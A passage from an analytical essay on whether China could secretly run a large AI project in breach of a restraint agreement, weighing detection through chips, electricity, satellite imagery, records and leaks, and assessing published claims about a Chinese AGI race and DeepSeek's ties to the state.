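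### What would a secret project need?

A project with the computing power of 100,000 H100s could match the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 in about six months at the speed assumed earlier.

| Need | Roughly how much | Does Party control hide it? | What foreigners might still notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 H100s, or more of a weaker chip | Largely, if the chips are Chinese | Import records, smuggling cases, shortages among other buyers |
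| Electricity | 150 to 220 megawatts | It hides the records, because the state owns the grid | Power lines and substations |
| Buildings | One very large site or several smaller ones | Only what is indoors | Construction and cooling equipment |
| Skilled people | About 200 researchers, plus technicians | Mostly | Leaks, and researchers who stop publishing |
| Data | Mostly text from the public internet | Yes | Heavy use of foreign AI models to generate training data |
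| Money | About $3 billion for the chips | Yes | A supplier's unexplained sales |

Money would be Beijing's smallest obstacle to building a hidden AI project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $3.1 billion, about 1% of the 2 trillion yuan that Beijing was reportedly preparing to spend on data centres.

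The research team could also be small, since DeepSeek credited only about 200 people on its R1 paper. But a secret site also needs a permanent repair crew, because large clusters break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians have to reseat cables, clean optical connectors and replace failed chips by hand.

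In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) argue that a government would be unlikely to hide a big cluster under the sea, in large part because of these repairs. The Chinese company Highlander already runs commercial data centres on the seabed off Hainan, but on a tiny scale. The researchers worry more about underground sites and data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings.

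### The paper trail

Chinese companies and local governments leave many public records, including applications for investment approval, invitations to bid, shareholder registrations and job advertisements. In July 2025 Bloomberg used such documents to find plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in the purchasing records that the Chinese military makes public.

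Several laws and restrictions have made this work harder:

- The State Secrets Law, in a revised version in force since May 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence. The revision also tells government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they got out.
- The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in July 2023, now covers any documents or data "related to national security and interests". It doesn't define the phrase, so a Chinese consultant can't be sure that collecting public tenders for a foreign client is legal. That spring, police had raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five of its Chinese staff.
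- In 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, cut many foreign universities off from its dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Some company-record services also block users outside the mainland, and courts have published far fewer judgments since 2020.

Foreign analysts can often get around a blocked website, for example with help from someone in China, but the Counter-Espionage Law makes giving that help dangerous. Records can also disappear, as Northwestern Polytechnical University's notices about its H200s did within weeks of the Reuters report.

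The greater weakness is that most of these discoveries involved purchases nobody was hiding. China's Government Procurement Law exempts purchases that involve national security or state secrets, so officials running a forbidden project wouldn't have to publish a tender. They would still need transformers, chillers and cables, and a listed supplier might report a large order without naming the customer. But an analyst who didn't already suspect a particular site would struggle to find that order among thousands of company reports.

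Documents are much more useful once there is a suspect site. In 2018 researchers identified internment camps in Xinjiang by matching satellite images with construction tenders, while Beijing was still denying that the camps existed. But many county governments were building those camps, and each published its own tenders. A single project run from Beijing would leave far fewer tenders to find.

### Who might talk?

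Unnamed Chinese insiders have told foreign reporters much of what the world knows about Beijing's dealings with AI companies, including the order to stop buying H200s, the terms of DeepSeek's funding and the travel restrictions. But hundreds of people probably knew about each of these matters, most of which were commercial. The penalties for leaking a classified project are much harsher. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security publicised the case of a former research-institute engineer sentenced to death for selling secrets to foreign agencies.

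Limits on foreign travel close off one of the safest ways for an insider to expose a secret project. The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme for years after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Western governments learned its scale largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected during a business trip to France in 1989. A Chinese scientist in his position would need permission to leave the country, and under this year's rules his wife and children might need it too.

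The new limits probably change little for the project's own staff, because the State Secrets Law already requires people who handle secrets to get approval before going abroad and restricts them for a period after they leave the job. The limits matter more for people on the edges of the project. An engineer at DeepSeek might notice that three colleagues had left for Inner Mongolia without explanation, or might have turned down an invitation to join them. Before 2026, that engineer could have mentioned this at a conference in Singapore.

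The travel limits also make it harder to infer a secret project from researchers' absence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Analysts could likewise look for AI researchers who disappear from journals and conferences. But if Beijing keeps many of its best engineers at home, one team's absence from a conference is weak evidence of a secret project, and companies also stop publishing for commercial reasons.

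Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international checks on clusters of almost any size, partly because a secret project involves many people even when the work is carefully divided among them. They also assume that governments would sign an international agreement only when fear of AI was widespread, which would give insiders a motive to speak. But a frightened Chinese technician would still need a safe way to reach someone abroad, and the Party is very good at blocking such contact.

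### How much electricity would it use?

A secret AI project's electricity use is harder to hide than its paperwork. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, reportedly draws about 300 megawatts for 200,000 Nvidia chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including servers, network and cooling. A project with 100,000 similar chips would therefore need about 150 megawatts, the figure Teague and colleagues use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 megawatts.

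A Chinese project might have to use Huawei's chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its Ascend 910C accelerators. According to the American consultancy SemiAnalysis, it does about 300 PFLOPS at FP16 and draws about 560 kilowatts. Matching 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s would take about 330 of them, or 127,000 accelerators, and 185 megawatts. If cooling adds a fifth, the total is about 220 megawatts. Older Huawei chips would need even more power.

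This is a lot of electricity for a building but not for Chinese industry. An aluminium smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year needs about 770 megawatts, more than three times as much. China's average demand in 2024 was about 1,100 gigawatts, so the project would use one five-thousandth of it. China's illegal bitcoin miners seem to draw more than ten times as much as the project would. But outsiders can estimate the miners' total from the bitcoin network itself, and an AI cluster sends out no such signal.

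Power lines are easier to see. Scher and colleagues point out that even publicly available satellite images show the transmission lines to smelters and desalination plants. Burying a line would take a long time, and the digging would be visible. They suggest that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre, but that would need Beijing's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) raises the possibility of getting grid data through espionage instead.

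Beijing could avoid building new power lines by taking over an old industrial site, such as a closed aluminium smelter, which already has a high-capacity grid connection and enormous halls. Chinese aluminium companies have been moving capacity from Shandong, where they burn coal, to Yunnan, which has hydropower.

Cooling equipment might still reveal a hidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres and need rows of cooling towers or large chillers. That much equipment looks odd beside such a small building. But 43% of very large commercial buildings in the United States have a cooling tower, so the same equipment would attract less attention on a big factory.

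Heat is a similar clue. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images show when a new data centre starts running. The images would be less helpful at a site where a furnace had already been running for twenty years.

### Could analysts follow the chips?

Foreigners could also look for missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think that all but about a million could probably be traced with more work. That million is their rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster in the world, and is ten times the size of the project imagined here.

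Smuggled chips alone could supply a hidden project. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on indictments and investigative reporting to count nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that reached China by the end of 2025, and the true number is probably higher. Most presumably went to commercial buyers, but the state could acquire some of them without importing more, and no American record would show where they ended up.

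Diverting Huawei's chips would be harder to hide. The 127,000 accelerators in the example are well over half of the 200,000 that American officials thought Huawei could make in 2025. If that many had gone to an unnamed customer, labs such as Zhipu that were waiting for Huawei hardware would have noticed the shortage and probably complained. Beijing could reduce the shortage by spreading the purchase over several years, and it will matter less as Huawei's output grows.

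### What would splitting it up achieve?

Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each would be harder to spot than one site with 100,000, and a hundred sites with 1,000 each would be harder still. But smaller sites are slower. The times below assume that the chips run at a third of their rated speed.

| H100s at one site | Power with Nvidia chips | Power with Huawei chips | Time to 10²⁴ calculations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
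|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 220 MW | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 22 MW | 3.5 days | 5 weeks | 9.5 years |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 2.2 MW | 5 weeks | 11 months | 95 years |

Satellite images work well for finding data centres down to about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten base this on a test in which a computer program examined images of known data centres. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four of those. A 1-megawatt data centre uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt one fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

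The test also covered sites that nobody was hiding. According to the study, if a government tried hard to conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, foreigners could not rule out its existence, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Whether splitting a project across sites helps hide it depends on what the pledge forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposed agreements that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. To break the highest limit within a year, Beijing would need about 100,000 H100s working together. It could spread them over several sites, but sending huge amounts of data between the sites would slow training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that developers are getting better at training across sites.

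If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, a violator would not need to link sites. A single building with 1,000 H100s could exceed it in five weeks, using about as much power as a large hospital. A hundred such buildings could each run a separate forbidden experiment. So a stricter cap on training compute would do more to restrain AI but would also be much easier to break in secret.

Splitting the project across many sites would also increase the risk of leaks. A hundred sites need a hundred sets of guards, technicians and local officials, any of whom might talk. Beijing would have to weigh that risk against the risk of satellites spotting a larger site.

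### The missile silos of 2021

China has already tried to build a large project in secret. In the summer of 2021, American researchers used commercial satellite images to find three fields of what appeared to be nuclear missile silos, which Beijing had not announced.

| Field | Construction began | Researchers disclosed it | Delay | Apparent silos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen, Gansu | March 2020 | Late June 2021 | 15 months | 120 |
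| Hami, Xinjiang | February 2021 | Late July 2021 | About 5 months | 110 |
| Ordos, Inner Mongolia | April or May 2021 | Mid-August 2021 | 3 to 4 months | 40 |

The dates come from Kristensen and Korda (2021), who track nuclear weapons at the Federation of American Scientists. Korda found the Hami field in commercial images. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, the site covered about 800 square kilometres, with the silos about three kilometres apart in an almost perfect grid. Builders had put dome-shaped shelters over at least 14 silos to hide the work. The same shelters stood at Yumen and at a known missile training area, so they helped to identify the site. Researchers found the later fields faster once they knew the pattern, although those fields were also newer when the search began.

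Party control did not help with concealment here, because the researchers needed no Chinese informant, document or official, and the secrecy laws don't apply to satellites. A huge data centre in an empty desert would be at similar risk of detection. Its halls, substations and cooling equipment show up clearly in satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

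In other ways a data centre is much harder to monitor. Hardly anything else looks like 120 silos in a grid, whereas China has many data centres and keeps building more. Satellite images can't show the type or number of chips indoors, let alone what they are computing. So an analyst who found a new data centre would still have to work out who was using it and whether the pledge allowed that use.

A hidden project could also start training before outsiders found it. xAI got the first 100,000 chips at Colossus running in 122 days. If a Chinese project were built as quickly and outsiders took five months to find it, as they did with the Hami field, it could have been training for a month by then. If they took 15 months, as they did with Yumen, its first model would have been ready long before.

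The silos may also make China look easier to catch than it is. Two political scientists writing on the site Good Authority mention speculation that Beijing wanted outsiders to see the silos, perhaps so it could keep some empty and make its missiles harder to target. A government breaking a restraint pledge would have no such reason to let outsiders see its work.

The same article argues that US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, had probably known about the sites long before the researchers did. It may have kept quiet to protect its intelligence sources or to avoid public pressure for a tougher line on Beijing. If the American government discovered a secret AI project, it might likewise know that China had broken its pledge but be unwilling to share the evidence.

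### Inside a declared data centre

Beijing could do many kinds of forbidden work without a secret building. Suppose it declared the Zhengzhou site, with its 100,000 AI cards, and foreign analysts confirmed that the buildings matched the declaration. A ministry could still rent 5,000 of those cards for three weeks and train an existing model to break into foreign software. At about $2 per card per hour, this would cost roughly $5 million.

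Nothing outside the building would change. Outsiders would already know about the site, its chips would already be in the declared total, and its power lines and cooling towers would look the same. Even a good thermal image would show only that the chips were busy, as they would be when serving customers. Hourly usage records might give a clue, but Chinese officials hold them, and 5,000 cards would barely affect the site's total.

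A forbidden computing job needs a cover story only if outsiders can ask about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, which would look suspicious, whereas a $5 million job could plausibly be almost anything. To find out what the job was, foreigners would need access to the chips or their records, which Beijing would have to grant.

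If outsiders failed to detect the project itself, they would have to wait for an insider to talk or for someone to use the model. If someone used it to break into a foreign network, investigators might notice how skilful the attack was, but they would find it hard to prove that the attackers had used a forbidden model rather than one that anybody can download.

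## What evidence is there for a covert Chinese AGI project?

No public document, named witness or satellite image shows a secret Chinese project to build AGI. Warnings about one have still shaped the American debate since 2024, and people who repeat them often run together three claims:

- China already has a covert AGI project.
- China would start one if it signed a restraint pledge.
- China's AI labs already serve the state.

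Judging by the public record, China probably has no large secret AGI project now. That may be weak evidence of what Beijing would do after signing a pledge, which nobody can predict with confidence. Beijing has promised no limit on AI development, so it has little to hide today, but it could start a secret project the week after a pause began. The labs do serve the state, but in a more limited way than the warnings suggest, and a lab might help the army plan truck routes without joining any race to AGI.

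### Who makes these claims, and what do they rest on?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that China could compete by building bigger data centres than the United States and stealing American labs' methods. He supports the first part with the facts that Chinese factories can make chips good enough for AI and that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

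Aschenbrenner never claims that a Chinese AGI project exists. He describes what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions, and proposes planning for an all-out Chinese effort. He also allows that the Party might see AI as a threat and stifle it with regulation, though he wouldn't count on it. Planning for a dangerous rival is sensible, but it is a mistake to quote his planning assumption as a finding.

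In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. This was the top recommendation in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The report runs to almost 800 pages, but it mentions AGI only where it recommends the American programme, and it gives no evidence for Helberg's statement. As The Decoder noted, it does refer to China's "state-led and seemingly private efforts" in the field. That phrase casts doubt on the companies' independence but names no company.

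*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposed the commission's idea. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that China would sabotage such an American project before it could succeed. They also expect a pause without verification to fail, because each country would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. This argument rests on incentives and applies to Washington as much as to Beijing.

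The paper by Hendrycks and his colleagues also suggests that Beijing would have a reason to hide an AGI project even if it had made no pledge, because a rival can't easily sabotage a project it hasn't found. But hiding a very large project could delay it, since they estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, gives the most vivid account of a Chinese project. In the story, the Chinese leadership commits to the race in mid-2026 and begins merging the country's AI research around a fictional company called DeepCent. It moves the work to a guarded zone beside a nuclear power station, and early in 2027 Chinese spies steal the best American model. As a forecast in the form of a story, the scenario can suggest what analysts might look for, but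 it isn't evidence that anything has happened. In late November 2026, months after the merger begins in the story, the real Chinese labs were still competing with one another, and DeepSeek's founder still controlled nearly all its votes.

Two other American reports are about the labs' ties to the state. The House Select Committee on the CCP published an investigation of DeepSeek in April 2025, using company records, technical tests and outside estimates. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) bases his argument about the Party's control mostly on laws and official plans. These include the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires all organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and the policy of military-civil fusion. Remler concludes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political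 room to refuse the Party, though he acknowledges that practical friction slows the army down. The law shows what Beijing could demand from a lab, which may be very different from what it has demanded.

| Source | What it claims about China | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | The Party will race for AGI once it sees what is at stake | Assumption, with real figures on chips and electricity |
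| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | China is close enough that America needs a crash programme | Analogy with the atomic bomb |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Both countries would keep working in secret during an unverified pause | Reasoning about incentives, and analogy with arms control |
| *AI 2027* | Nothing about the present; it imagines a national effort from mid-2026 | A forecast |
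| House Select Committee on the CCP | DeepSeek sends data to China, censors for the Party and uses restricted chips | Documents, tests and estimates |
| Remler | Any Chinese company can become a tool of the state | Laws and official plans |

None of the six offers evidence of a secret AGI project that is already running.

### A secret project that did exist

Better evidence for concern comes from a different technology. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a hidden, state-run effort to copy the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

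A team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. It produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi who heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, is responsible for China's wider chip strategy, which includes the project.

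Nobody outside the laboratory was supposed to know what the team was building, or even that its members were there. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside, he recognised old colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by those names. Huawei kept its own chip teams apart from one another, and many of their staff slept on site during the week. Intermediary companies sometimes hid who was buying the parts.

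China's EUV lithography project shows that Beijing can run a large technical project in secret, using a company to do much of the work, and that experts can misjudge how far along such a project is. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, when the Chinese prototype was already generating EUV light.

The comparison with AGI has limits. The account rests mainly on two anonymous people, though others confirmed parts of it. Beijing had already announced its general goal of making its own chips, and it had signed nothing that forbade the machine. It had particular reasons to hide the work, since the team needed export-restricted Japanese parts and engineers who had signed confidentiality agreements with ASML. The state also had to organise the effort because no Chinese company could have built such a machine alone, whereas several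 private companies already build strong AI models with their own money.

The timing of the EUV prototype's disclosure makes the lack of leaks about AGI less reassuring. China began recruiting foreign-based chip experts in 2019, and the prototype became public six years later. There were earlier signs of the research: one former ASML scientist's team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a state institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. But these didn't show that a machine was running.

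### What does "general AI" mean in Chinese documents?

The state also funds research that aims beyond today's chatbots, so chatbots alone are a poor guide to Chinese ambitions. In 2022 William Hannas and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified 30 Chinese institutions doing research relevant to "general" AI, including work on brain-inspired computing and on connecting brains to computers. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was founded in 2020. A secret project could recruit from these institutes, but CSET found them through their published work, so they are evidence of an open state programme.

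Translation causes further confusion. The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, puts "general" before "artificial", and translators render it as either "general AI" or "AGI". Luong explains that in Chinese official documents it means broadly capable AI, without claiming that it equals human intelligence. Officials using the term may be thinking about factory productivity. A reader who takes every instance to mean AGI in the American commission's sense will mistake documents about industrial policy for evidence of an AGI race.

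At least one Chinese company is openly pursuing AGI, meaning AI that matches human capabilities. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told the company's investors in May 2026 that he was committed to AGI, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Much of what the project produces is free to download.

### Does DeepSeek work for the army?

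The Chinese military wants to use DeepSeek's models. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from that year in which army bodies mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology to help it drive itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, which they thought would take a team of planners 48 hours.

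None of this shows that DeepSeek took part. The company publishes its models' weights, so anyone, including an army contractor, can download them without asking. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Meta's Llama in the same way, and nobody concluded from this that Meta was working for Beijing.

A senior American official made a stronger allegation in June 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. The official also said that procurement records for the army and the defence industry mentioned the company more than 150 times. Those mentions could refer to models that the buyers downloaded without DeepSeek's help. Willing help would be much more significant, but the official was anonymous and no public document supports the claim.

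The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, claimed that DeepSeek was failing until state agencies, military contractors and state-owned firms poured in money and equipment, according to the Washington Examiner's *China's AI 'myth'* (2025). The think tank's researchers pointed to suppliers such as Sugon, a server maker under American sanctions, and to two companies linked to the state's asset regulator that had allegedly given DeepSeek early financing.

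Neither company appears in the shareholder reports of High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. The think tank took this as a sign that official records hide the state's role, but the reports would also omit the companies if they had never invested. Before the funding round of June 2026, Liang controlled every vote in DeepSeek, which makes hidden state owners unlikely. Loans and subsidies could still have gone unnoticed. Buying servers from Sugon is weak evidence of state involvement, because Chinese companies have few large domestic suppliers to choose from.

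### How many restricted chips does DeepSeek have?

The House committee reported that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips "currently restricted" from export to China. It relied partly on an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000:

| Nvidia chip | Estimated number | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, until 2022 |
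| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No, not without a licence |

The word "currently" matters because five-sixths of these chips could have reached DeepSeek legally before Washington tightened its rules. Only the H100s suggest smuggling, and DeepSeek could have rented those abroad, since the estimate covers access and not just ownership. The committee also cited arrests in Singapore. Prosecutors there charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers, but the charges did not establish that any had reached DeepSeek.

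Even if every chip in the estimate exists, DeepSeek's fleet is modest, equal to about 28,000 H100s in speed at the precision common in training. Running at a third of its rated speed, it would need about 21 months to match the computing that went into xAI's Grok 4. DeepSeek has raised a great deal of money since the estimate was made in early 2025, so its fleet may now be larger. But smuggling by a company that is trying to keep up would not show that a state project exists.

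### The case that Beijing is not racing to AGI

Several analysts think the American debate misreads what Beijing wants. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), people in Washington sometimes talk about a "race to AGI", while discussion in Beijing focuses on industrial uses that help the economy. Beijing's targets for 2030 are an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. Those targets fit a plan to use AI in places like hospitals and car plants. A government that expected machines to replace most human thinking by 2030 would set very different ones.

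Later policy mostly fits this view. Luong notes that the State Council's "AI+" initiative, issued in August 2025, made widespread adoption the organising principle of AI policy. Although she wrote her paper for the commission that had called for an American Manhattan Project sixteen months earlier, she describes a Chinese strategy of winning through "ubiquitous adoption" instead of "a single breakthrough model".

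The money is also spread widely. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into more than 9,600 AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a New York Times report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. That averages about $19 million each. The national AI fund has about $8.2 billion and put only about 3% of it into DeepSeek. A government concentrating its resources on one project would not spend this way, unless it funded that project from a budget outsiders can't see.

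Private labs also do most of China's leading AI work, and many of them publish their model weights. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. If Beijing were trying to get ahead in secret, it would be odd to let its best companies release weights that American rivals can study the same day. But a published model doesn't reveal what a lab is training next, and Beijing could order labs to stop publishing.

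Luong cites estimates that the four biggest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than eight times as much as China's main cloud companies excluding ByteDance. A secret project with 100,000 H100s would use only about 4% of China's official compute total, so scarcity doesn't rule one out. But those chips would come from labs that are already short of them and are trying to match American models.

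Luong leaves open whether China's approach is "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity". If Beijing stresses applications only because it lacks the chips to lead at the frontier, its priorities could change once Huawei makes enough. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names both industry constraints and government policy as reasons Chinese developers compete in other ways, so more chips would remove only one of those reasons.

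### What changed in 2026

The claim that America wants AGI while China wants better factories was never entirely accurate, and it has become harder to defend this year.

The most important new evidence is a Wall Street Journal story in Mint, *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). It reports that Beijing was alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software automatically, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August Zhipu said it had. This is a direct case of the government pressing private labs towards a dangerous capability, but the story doesn't explain how officials applied the pressure, and Zhipu had commercial reasons to build such a model anyway.

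Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, also told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, under the name "Touch High Project". Many researchers think such systems are the most likely route to very rapid progress, because each generation could help build the next. Tang also promised to spend billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions. DeepSeek and Zhipu were both expanding with AGI as the stated aim. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department, and that Zhipu planned to use the proceeds of a Chinese stock-market listing to pursue AGI.

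Chinese officials seem comfortable with labs stating AGI ambitions openly. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at a Tencent event that he wanted to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China. Local authorities co-hosted the event and senior Beijing officials attended, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*. In February, Xi visited a technology park outside the capital and praised China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. But the displays he saw there included a robot threading a needle, and the New York Times still concluded that China's leaders put near-term uses ahead of AGI.

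Party theorists have begun to discuss runaway AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), the Party's leading theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned in mid-November that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The policy analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Still, it's now hard to argue that the Party hasn't heard of the idea. An official who believes the warning has a reason to support limits, but also a reason to want China to build such a system first.

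According to the post, Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously, but not yet AI that far exceeds humans. If China's leadership thinks the same way, it would see AGI as a very valuable industrial technology. That would justify heavy investment, but not necessarily the cost and risk of keeping a project secret.

Beijing is therefore racing harder than RAND's description of 2025 suggested, at least to catch up with particular American models. In September a Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". But Chinese companies are racing openly, announcing their goals, raising money for them and releasing the results. Beijing also passed up a chance to take over DeepSeek, the country's most famous lab. There was speculation that the state's main semiconductor fund would lead DeepSeek's first funding round, but Liang reportedly put up the largest share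 himself.

### How well does each claim hold up?

The absence of leaks is weak evidence that China has no secret project. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% estimate that one exists. If such a project would have had a 30% chance of leaking by now, the lack of leaks lowers that estimate only to about 15%. If a leak had been 80% likely, the estimate would fall to about 5%. The EUV project suggests that a 30% chance of leaking is more realistic for the early years, and a project that began after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would be only four years old.

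A better argument against a covert project is that China has little need for one. No agreement forbids China to build AGI, several Chinese companies are openly trying, and the government can download their published models or summon their founders. A secret national effort would compete with these companies for chips and engineers. Its main benefit would be protection from foreign spies and saboteurs, which has some value because the Party does worry about foreign interference. The army and the intelligence services almost certainly adapt models in classified facilities, as their American counterparts do. But a large hidden project meant to reach AGI ahead of the private labs looks unlikely today.

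A pledge would strengthen the motive for a secret project, especially a pledge to pause, because work could then continue only in secret. The EUV case shows that Beijing could organise one, but intent is much harder to establish. The closest precedent is the September 2015 agreement between Xi and Barack Obama that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own industries. The security company FireEye found far fewer Chinese intrusions in the following months, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing Beijing of breaking the agreement.

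This one case is not enough for a confident prediction, but it makes secret cheating plausible, particularly on a pause or a strict cap. The warnings from Aschenbrenner and from Hendrycks and his colleagues are most useful here, because they describe a temptation any signatory would face, and reasoning about incentives is a fair way to assess an agreement that doesn't exist yet.

The best-supported claim is that the labs already serve the state. Chinese labs censor their chatbots as regulators require, and the army uses their models. The United States put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, alleging that its research helped to modernise the Chinese military. The public record does not show that any leading private lab runs secret research for the state. But the Mythos episode suggests that Beijing can influence what a lab works on, which may matter more for a restraint pledge than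 whether a hidden laboratory exists. If officials wanted a forbidden model, they might ask a company that had already built something close to it.

### What should change a reader's mind?

| Claim | Evidence that should make it more believable | Evidence that should make it less believable |
|---|---|---|
| China has a secret AGI project now | Dozens of leading researchers leave rival labs with no visible new employer; a large batch of Huawei chips goes to an unnamed state buyer; an insider leaves China and describes it | State institutes and private labs keep publishing models close to the best in the world |
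| China would start one after signing a pledge | Beijing insists on exempting military and state laboratories; it conceals a serious accident that it had promised to report | Beijing accepts the same limits for state laboratories; it reports an accident that embarrasses it |
| Chinese labs serve the state | A contract names a lab as a military supplier; a lab builds a special model for the army | A lab turns down an official request and suffers no punishment |

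A lab that stopped publishing its weights might be joining a state project, but it might also want to charge for its best model, as most American companies do, or be following the CAC's new advice to manage open models more tightly. It would be more suspicious if several rivals stopped in the same month without a commercial explanation and some of their senior engineers also disappeared from public view.

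Ownership could mislead in the same way. If a state fund bought a controlling stake in DeepSeek, the purchase would attract headlines about a Chinese Manhattan Project. But it would also appear in the company register, so officials planning to break a pledge in secret might avoid it.

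## How do the United States and China compare on openness and enforcement?

Beijing would be unlikely to accept limits that didn't also apply to Washington, so a serious restraint agreement would have to cover both countries. The two seem to have opposite weaknesses. In the United States, reporters, lawsuits and unhappy employees make a breach hard to hide, but the federal government has little legal power over AI labs. In China, officials can stop a company within days, but outsiders would struggle to find out whether the officials themselves were cheating.

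This trade-off holds up fairly well for companies but less well for governments, because Washington classifies its own most sensitive AI work. Chinese labs also reveal more about their finished models than most leading American labs do, which the trade-off doesn't account for.

### What do American states make labs disclose?

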